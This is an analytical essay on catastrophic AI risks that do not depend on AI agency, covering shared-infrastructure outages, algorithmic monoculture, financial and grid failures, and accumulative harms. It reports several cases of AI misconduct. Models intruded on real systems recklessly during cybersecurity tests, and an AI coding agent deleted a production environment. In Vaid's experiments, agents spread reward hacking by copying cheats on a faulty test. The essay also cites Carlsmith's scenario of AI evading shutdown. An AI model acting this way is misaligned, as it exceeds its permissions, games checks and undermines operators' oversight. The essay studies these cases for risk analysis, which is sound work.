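# How to weigh catastrophic risks from AI systems that lack agency

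## Define what counts as an AI catastrophe without agency

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that it causes, or helps to cause, harm on the scale of a severe pandemic, a major war or worse. In the best-known version, a machine develops goals that conflict with human ones and gains enough power to act on them. Other versions don't require such a machine. A flaw in one widely used model could disable hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. Smaller harms could weaken a society for years until an ordinary shock causes it to collapse. People could also use an AI system as a weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment alongside machines that depart from their makers' intentions, and argues that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor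 hostility.

An AI catastrophe without agency is one that happens through a *non-agentic pathway*, a causal route that would still lead to catastrophe even if none of the AI systems involved had objectives of their own. The distinction matters when dividing money or attention among AI risks, because research on the goals of AI systems does little to prevent catastrophes that don't depend on those goals.

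### Consciousness, objectives and planning

Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate three properties. One is consciousness, or subjective experience, and none of the main arguments about catastrophe depends on it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the philosophical literature, that even the argument about power-seeking machines depends on skill at tasks useful for gaining power, not on consciousness. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a Brookings policy commentary, argues that treating consciousness as the mark of "real" danger delays action on harms from systems that do just what their designers told them to do, such as trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash while optimising for speed and profit.

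*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building powerful AI without goals, calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to match its data has no preferences, but it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight. A language model that has only learned to imitate human text also has no preferences until its developers train it further on instructions and human feedback. A system can prefer an outcome in this sense without wanting anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point in terms of behaviour, since a chess program reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and we don't need to assume that it wants to win.

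Objectives can also come from outside the system, as when a person sets a task and the system pursues it only until the task is done. Below, an objective counts as a system's *own* when it guides the system beyond or against what anyone asked of it.

Finally, planning means using a model of the world to choose actions for their consequences. A thermostat has a target but does not plan. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, does plan, because it searches through possible moves and their results. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily planning, because it would have to produce the text in order to bring about some outcome.

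*Agency* is the capacity to make and carry out plans in pursuit of one's own objectives. It does not imply consciousness. Companies use the word "agent" more loosely, for any product that works through many steps by itself, whoever set the goal. Switching between the two uses causes a good deal of confusion.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The standard account of danger from goal-directed AI is that of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He concentrates on systems with three properties:

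- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it has objectives, draws on models of how the world works to plan how to reach them, and carries the plans out.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. A system with this property could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks it, since its model ends at the edge of the board.

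The three belong together because power helps with almost any objective, and a planner that understands this has a reason to acquire power and resist correction, even if its objective is dull. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay. He put the chance of existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

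Non-agentic pathways drop some or all of these conditions.

| Route | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Failure of shared infrastructure | Not needed; wide use of a mediocre model is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Build-up of smaller harms | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| People using AI as a tool | Usually needed, in the field where they use it | People can supply it | People can supply it |

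Perhaps surprisingly, the definition does not require advanced capability. Sienicki and Sienicki note that quite limited systems can create hard problems of control when organisations deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions. The harm can also build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes an "accumulative" kind of catastrophe from the sudden, decisive kind that Carlsmith and most earlier writers had in mind.

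Dropping conditions makes a route easier to enter, but it may also make the route less likely to end in the worst outcomes. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not try to keep that power when people intervene. He finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it reached an existential scale.

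This objection is serious, but it assumes that people are able and willing to intervene in time. A person directing the system may resist intervention. If a failure spreads in minutes, correction comes after the damage. If the harm grows out of competition, each participant may see the problem and still be unable to stop it alone. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay on interacting AI-driven institutions, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or automated agency is the cause. Such stories show that the idea is coherent, but they are little evidence of how probable it is. The objection therefore remains strong against claims about extinction, but it is much weaker against claims about a million deaths, which could happen even if people noticed the problem and fixed it a month late.

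### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts were sorting AI risks into two categories. *Misuse* covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. *Accident* covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which covers harm caused by competition and other risks that arise from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single faulty system or malicious user behind them.

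Their example is the First World War. Europe's trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but according to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause a war that few of them wanted.

The perspectives differ in the remedies they suggest. An analyst of misuse thinks about changing a malicious person's motives or access, and an analyst of accidents thinks about making an engineer more careful. From the structural perspective, the level of risk would stay much the same if any one of these people behaved differently. It may therefore be more useful to ask what conditions made a catastrophe likely than who triggered it, as with an avalanche on a steep slope.

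Real cases seldom fit only one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the company's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash was an accident with a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, concludes that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. When ranking risks, adding up three separate totals would therefore risk double counting, since the Uber crash would appear in two of them.

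The division also does not separate catastrophes that need AI systems with goals from those that don't. A machine that seeks power against its designers' wishes is behaving in unintended ways, so its behavior counts as an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition. If companies hand more and more control to such machines because their rivals are doing so, there is also a structural cause. The three labels are still useful for finding remedies.

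### How large is a catastrophe?

A *catastrophe* is harm above a stated threshold, such as one million deaths. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three existential endpoints: extinction, irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all real influence over the long-term future. Evidence for one endpoint is not evidence for another. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people are spread out and live in different circumstances.

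In public debate, people define AI catastrophe loosely. AI researchers trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation.

Catastrophe is hard to define even in careful surveys. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equivalent, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn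 that small changes in the wording could move individual risks across the 10% threshold they use for comparison.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how much harm the definition requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that a panel of experts gave in May and June 2026. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert's probability was 62%. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The second probability is about 12 to 62 times lower, though the comparison is rough because the institute does not split the 62% by pace of progress. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 62% in a discussion of extinction. Among the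 likeliest causes of the smaller event, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system with agency.

### Judge the pathway, not the product

Defining the class by the kind of system involved, with chatbots and classifiers on one side and agents on the other, would have been awkward in 2019. It is unworkable now that many commercial systems plan, use tools and work for hours without supervision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that tools naturally evolve towards agency, because systems that can adapt their plans do better on complex tasks. If so, a class of "non-agentic products" would shrink every year even though the risks in question remained. The same model may also answer single questions in one product and run a long project in another. And it is often hard to tell from outside whether a system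 is planning at all. Carlsmith, for example, could not settle the question for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

The pathway to catastrophe is easier to judge. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a future full of AI agents, including military drones that pursue targets and AI chief executives that pursue shareholder value. None of these agents has unbounded goals, and catastrophe comes from the interaction of many separate harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise traces each risk from hazard to event to consequence, and treats intent as a separate dimension.

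The test is whether the catastrophe would still happen if the system had no objectives of its own but its abilities, its connections and the people around it stayed the same. Applying it means retracing the chain of events, which should include every AI system involved, because several parts that do no planning can together form a system that plans.

A nuclear war prompted by AI-improved surveillance would be a clear case of an AI catastrophe without agency. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could improve the processing of surveillance data until a state fears that its rival can find and destroy its hidden missiles. In a crisis, that state is under pressure to strike first. The software only sorts data and needs no objectives for this to happen, and the war that follows need not involve any AI.

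Carlsmith's scenario is a clear case of a catastrophe that requires agency. A system gathers resources and evades shutdown because doing so serves its objective. Without that objective, it would have no reason to do either, and the catastrophe could not happen this way.

Four incidents from 2026 are harder to classify. The AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In July the company described the cases it then knew of as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. In September it judged the models more harshly, finding that they had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on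 the real internet, and that they had been reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

If the test removes only the system's own objectives, the intrusions probably still happen, so they narrowly count as non-agentic. If it also removes the assigned task, they don't happen, because an open connection does no damage until something spends hours working through it. The definition of a non-agentic pathway favours the first version of the test. But recklessness that nobody asked for is partway to an objective of the system's own, and the harm depended on sustained planning. The incidents came nowhere near a catastrophe, and they are best treated as a mixed case and counted once, as evidence about accidents with systems that plan. They are poor evidence for harm from passive tools or from machines pursuing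 their own objectives.

Now that the class is defined, the next steps are to trace how each route could reach a stated threshold, estimate its probability and expected loss (the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm), and decide how far to rely on expected loss when the probabilities are tiny. The steps after that are to ask what further effort would achieve and to rank these risks against everyday harms and the risks from goal-directed AI.

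## Trace how shared infrastructure could fail

Cloud services, payment systems and power grids serve thousands of organisations at once, so a fault can harm people far beyond the company where it started. Most faults stay small. Judging the risk of catastrophe means working out why a few spread, how AI changes that, and what could make one far deadlier than any so far.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful vocabulary. A *hazard* is the event that sets off the harm, such as a faulty software update. *Vulnerability* is whatever makes a system suffer more from a given hazard. *Amplification* is the process that makes the harm outgrow the hazard, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in trade. *Latent risk* becomes active only in certain future conditions, such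 as the aftermath of another disaster. The paper compares the world to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a push that carries it over the ridge lets it roll on into another valley, which may represent a much worse state of the world.

They argue that three trends have made the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity, and dependence on technology that no individual fully understands. Connection also has benefits. If you tie together 100 ladders leaning against a wall, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, a large cloud provider may well fail less often than a server in an office cupboard, but when it fails, thousands of customers lose service at once. The framework helps sort causes, but it gives no probabilities.

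### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system's interactions *complex* if parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. He called its coupling *tight* if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no easy substitute. Complexity lets small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to work out what is happening. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they result from the design and not from unusual carelessness. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions.

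An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, fits this theory closely. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a database that many other AWS services rely on lost its internet address late on 19 October 2025. One program drew up lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program, running independently for safety, put the lists into effect. The failure then went as follows:

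1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in force, but then ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it acted.
2. A second copy applied a newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old list, which was now the live one. The database had no address, and the automation could not repair the error.

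Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them and tried to re-establish every connection at once. This took so long that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Later, new servers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed automatic health checks, which then took working equipment offline. Both the independent copies and the health checks were meant to make the system more reliable.

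AWS's account describes ordinary automation without AI. An outage in February 2026 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, also involved ordinary automation without AI. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about a quarter of the internet routes in one of the company's services.

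Perrow's theory has critics. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that training, spare capacity and close attention to small errors had allowed organisations to run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. The theory is also hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. It explains why some accidents are hard to foresee more convincingly than it predicts how many there will be.

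### One supplier, one model

Coupling lets a fault spread from one component to another. In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail at once because they share a supplier, model, input or flaw, so the fault doesn't need to spread between them.

The standard example is the failure on 19 July 2024 of CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new detection rule made the software compare 21 values when it had only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed the machine. Earlier tests had accepted anything in the 21st position, so they never exposed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike did not release the rule in stages. The rule crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).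 Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number were back online. DH Insights, a health technology site, puts the loss to Fortune 500 companies at $5 billion to $10 billion, and reports a study that found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data.

CrowdStrike's product contains machine-learning models, but the faulty rule was separate from them, so the case is only an analogy for AI failure. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is a closer example. Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that scores how likely each visitor to a website is to be a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The model uses a file listing the features to consider, and Cloudflare sends out a fresh copy every few minutes. A database change filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it past a limit of 200 features and crashed the software that handles web traffic. Because good and bad files alternated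 at first, the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked after six.

Some customers used an older version of the software that did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. As a result, sites set to block bots also blocked real people. With AI, this kind of failure is more worrying than an obvious crash, because people may not notice for some time that a model is giving the same wrong answer everywhere.

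Researchers call reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two employers who can each replace their own judgement with the same, more accurate algorithm. Each gains by switching, but if both switch, they can make worse hires overall, even without any malfunction, because nobody makes a second, independent assessment of the applicants.

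Buying from a second supplier may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions, however. In practice, companies surround their models with different instructions, data and checks, which should weaken the correlation somewhat.

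AI can also cause simultaneous failures indirectly. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and that organisations hurried to install patches. The US director of national intelligence blamed this patching for an outage of a classified network at the National Security Agency on 17 November 2026. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures that month. There is no evidence that the outages shared a single cause. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, writes that they probably aren't connected, though the weaknesses they reveal might be.

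### Feedback and speed

On 6 May 2010, an investment company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the two US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were hardly any new buyers. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%.

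An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and most were back to sensible levels about 15 minutes later. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some made at a cent a share. The causes are still disputed, partly because US prosecutors later charged a British trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to the fall. But none of the explanations involves a program with aims beyond its instructions, or AI in the modern sense.

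Automated systems can do serious damage before people manage to correct them, as happened at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated an old program, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that they had already been filled. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the problem to them. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million, and it survived only because outside investors rescued it.

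Safeguards can also create feedback. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email gateways failed under a combination of planned maintenance, extra traffic from its Teams service and the North American peak. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), these conditions together would have been harmless without a hidden software defect. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to the next, which then hit the same defect. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point, reached within two hours, and that waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as they restarted. The defect was months old, so engineers could not fix it by undoing a recent change. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the disruption at almost 24 hours. Microsoft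 ruled out AI as the cause.

Human correction also depends on people knowing that something is wrong and remembering how to do the job themselves. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without alerting operators, who did not realise for more than an hour that their lines were in trouble. There is also some evidence that AI erodes skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial and did not examine control rooms. Still, operators who take over from an automated system only in emergencies get little practice before they face the hardest cases.

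An outage at AWS in December 2025 may be the clearest case so far of an AI agent causing a failure of this kind, although Amazon disputes it. The Decoder relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes without intervening, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a cost-management service for 13 hours. According to the AI Incident Database, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Both accounts could be true, since Kiro could delete the environment only if its permissions allowed it.

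| Failure | AI's part | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | None; fixed trading rules | Over 20,000 trades cancelled | Minutes |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | None | Over $460 million | Stopped after 45 minutes; rescue within days |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | None in the fault itself | $5–10 billion for Fortune 500 firms | About 99% of machines within 10 days |
| AWS, October 2025 | None; ordinary automation | No company figure | Over 14 hours |
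| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The faulty file was input for an AI model | No company figure | 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for all |
| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | An AI agent made the change; Amazon blames user error | Small | 13 hours |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | None | Millions of dollars, by partners' rough estimate | Almost 24 hours |

### Finance

AI could make an episode like 2010 worse by making traders more alike. If many funds used similar models trained on similar data, they would tend to hold similar investments and interpret bad news in the same way, so they would sell together. Falling prices would then push other funds past their risk limits, and lenders would demand more collateral, forcing further sales. This could happen even if each fund had managed its own risk sensibly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) makes the general point that firms'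 collective behaviour can threaten stability even when regulators have each firm's risks under control.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a separate problem. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that financial firms named. If one of them withdrew a model or released a faulty version, many firms could lose fraud checks or credit decisions at the same time.

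The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports the view of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that firms had yet to deploy advanced AI, such as agents, in risky ways. But the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* says that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asks for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Payments matter because of bank runs. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, mostly by phone and computer. Software agents managing people's savings could react to the same rumour in minutes.

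It is not yet known whether AI traders would follow the herd, and the Bank is running simulations to find out, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). One early result, from Hansen and Lee's Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), is mildly reassuring. They ran language models through a trading experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. The models relied more on their own information than the professionals had, and copied other traders less. However, they did herd when explicitly told to maximise profit, which is what a real trading firm would want. The experiment also gave each trader private information, so it tested imitation and not the simpler danger that thousands of copies of one model draw the same conclusion from the same public news.

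### Electricity

A power grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops below its target (50 cycles per second in Europe, 60 in North America), and equipment disconnects to prevent damage. Operators keep enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any one large power station or line, a rule known as N-1. This rule works well against independent failures but offers much less protection when many devices with the same settings respond to a disturbance at once.

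The power grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025. According to a factual report published that October by the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the failure began with rising voltage rather than a change in frequency. The rise caused power plants to disconnect automatically. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. The final collapse took less than half a minute, and operators needed about 16 hours to restore the whole transmission network. AI played no part, but the mechanism is the one to worry about, because the devices together brought down the grid even though each protected itself correctly.

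An incident in Virginia on 10 July 2024 is more closely linked to AI, though only as a user of grid electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) examined it in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). A fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had backup systems that switch a site to its own power after three dips within a minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared almost at once, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid coped easily, but with far more data centres, the same rule could remove several times as much demand. Training large AI models adds further strain because thousands of chips start and pause in step, so a site's power use can swing sharply within seconds.

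AI has played a smaller role inside control rooms. Operators use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and in 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to help staff handle reports of out-of-service equipment. A mistaken summary can mislead staff, but it can't open a circuit breaker by itself. Shared forecasts may be the more serious weakness. If neighbouring operators, power traders and battery owners all relied on one weather model, a drop in wind that the model missed would leave them all short of power in the same hour, when each had planned to buy from the others.

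Grids and computing also depend on each other. Haranas describes how an underground cable fault in October 2026 cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, and a control error then kept backup power from taking over properly. Services were down for about six hours, affecting banks, courts and hospitals. If grid operators come to rely on cloud-based AI to restore power, a failure in either the grid or the cloud service could delay repairs to the other.

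### Agents that copy one another

Most of these examples involve fixed rules. AI agents can change their behaviour in response to what they see, so their mistakes could become correlated even if they were not at first. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code designed to pass the faulty test, but they could submit honest work that failed or report the fault.

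Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label on a cheat affected whether agents copied it, but some copied even rejected cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether those submissions had passed. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

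Nobody coordinated the cheating. In a separate test, about as many agents cheated when the cheater recommended the cheat in a chat message (53 of 84) as when it sent no such message (54), so persuasion seems to have been unnecessary. A simpler explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to do the same thing when they face the same obstacle and see the same way round it. This is good evidence that correlated misbehaviour can arise without a common plan.

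Vaid's experiments are much weaker evidence about infrastructure. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents in the networks were a monoculture by design, since they all used the same model. Claude Opus 5.5, from a different company, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival did. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%.

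Maintenance agents at several utilities might learn from a shared log that skipping a slow safety check gets a job approved. Vaid's results make that more believable, but they don't show how often it would happen or whether the skipped check would matter.

### From an outage to a million deaths

Every failure described above ended within hours or days and killed few people. The 2003 blackout shows how far these events were from a catastrophe. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, a city of roughly eight million people. At that rate, a worldwide blackout of the same length would kill about 90,000 people. The comparison is crude, since poorer countries have fewer backup generators but also depend less on electricity. Even so, it suggests that a one-day failure, however widespread, would probably kill far fewer than a million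 people.

To become catastrophic, an infrastructure failure would first have to last long enough to exhaust emergency stocks. Hospitals keep fuel for their generators, shops hold some food, and water companies store chemicals, but these stocks run down over days or weeks. Software faults are usually quick to reverse because the machines survive. Physical damage takes much longer to repair, and large transformers can take years to replace. Software can in principle cause such damage. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a diesel generator by switching its connection to the grid at the wrong moments. But they chose those moments deliberately, and an accidental fault would have to do something similar at many sites despite equipment designed to prevent it.

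The failure would also have to disable the people and tools that normally fix it. In each precedent, help came from something that still worked. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and technicians repaired CrowdStrike's damage from computers that had not crashed. But outages have already disabled some of the tools people use to respond. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to the control panel for their own websites because the login page relied on a service that had failed. AWS's customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. In a much worse case, electricity, telecommunications and cloud computing would fail across a continent, and each would need the others to restart. No one has shown that this could happen, and operators keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity.

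A million people could also die less visibly, from poverty and hunger. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so a million more would raise the total by less than 2%. Friedman and Schady (2009), at the World Bank, projected that the 2008 financial crisis would lead to 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. A crisis would have to be at least 20 times as deadly to cause a million such deaths, although a full count would include other ages, regions and years. A market crash that exchanges reverse in an afternoon would not cause deaths in this way. A long collapse of payments or trade might, particularly if it followed a poor harvest or coincided with a war. This seems to be the most plausible way for a financial failure to kill a million people, and AI would be only one of several causes.

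The record of contained failures is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only sixteen years. A period that short without a disaster would be unsurprising even if disasters happened once every few centuries, and AI is also changing the systems.

It is harder still to explain how the harm could be irreversible. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that as societies adopt more complex technology, they lose the equipment and knowledge that older methods required, so they may have nothing simpler to fall back on. They think it is unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse. But a broken system with no objectives does not resist repair, and survivors would have years to attempt it. An infrastructure failure probably could not end in extinction or permanent collapse unless something else kept people from rebuilding, such as a nuclear war or a society already too weak to organise the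 work.

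## Trace how smaller harms could add up

*Accumulative risk* is the risk that many smaller harms, such as job losses, disinformation and mass surveillance, weaken society until an ordinary shock causes collapse. A blackout, for example, does more damage in a society that is already poor, divided or badly governed. Researchers usually study the smaller harms separately from existential risk. If these everyday problems can add up to a catastrophe, some of the work on them also protects against the worst outcomes, and anyone who ranks the two as competing priorities will undervalue that work.

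### The accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sets out the *accumulative* hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and contrasts it with the *decisive* one, in which the catastrophe is abrupt and usually caused by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk is existential if society cannot recover from the final collapse. She compares the build-up to climate change, where individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

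Kasirzadeh compares the two pictures using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads and grows until it passes some threshold and the whole system changes abruptly. In the decisive picture, the disturbance comes from a single AI system that can reach almost everything, and nothing stops it. In the accumulative picture, many AI systems disturb different parts of economic, political and military life. Each disturbance reaches only some of the other parts, but they overlap, and as the damage mounts, society loses its ability to correct itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that none of the AI systems has to malfunction for this to happen.

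Losing resilience can make a society more vulnerable even if the shocks it faces do not change. Suppose, for illustration, that a society can absorb any shock up to a certain size, and that each doubling in size makes shocks at least that large a quarter as common. If the society's capacity halves, a shock too big for it becomes four times as likely in any given year. People would probably blame the final trigger, even though three-quarters of the risk came from the earlier decline. But the risk can still be small, because erosion multiplies the risks a society already faces. If the chance of an unmanageable shock was one in 100,000 a year, it is now one in 25,000.

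In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, democracies monitor their citizens much as autocracies do, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information, and cannot coordinate with one another because each has a crisis at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

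The figures are part of a thought experiment, so they are not evidence of how likely any of this is. The scenario also does little to show that erosion can turn an *ordinary* shock into a collapse, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A more useful scenario would start with a shock that societies have survived before, such as a deep recession or the 2003 blackout, and explain why a weakened society would not survive it.

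### Bales's three premises

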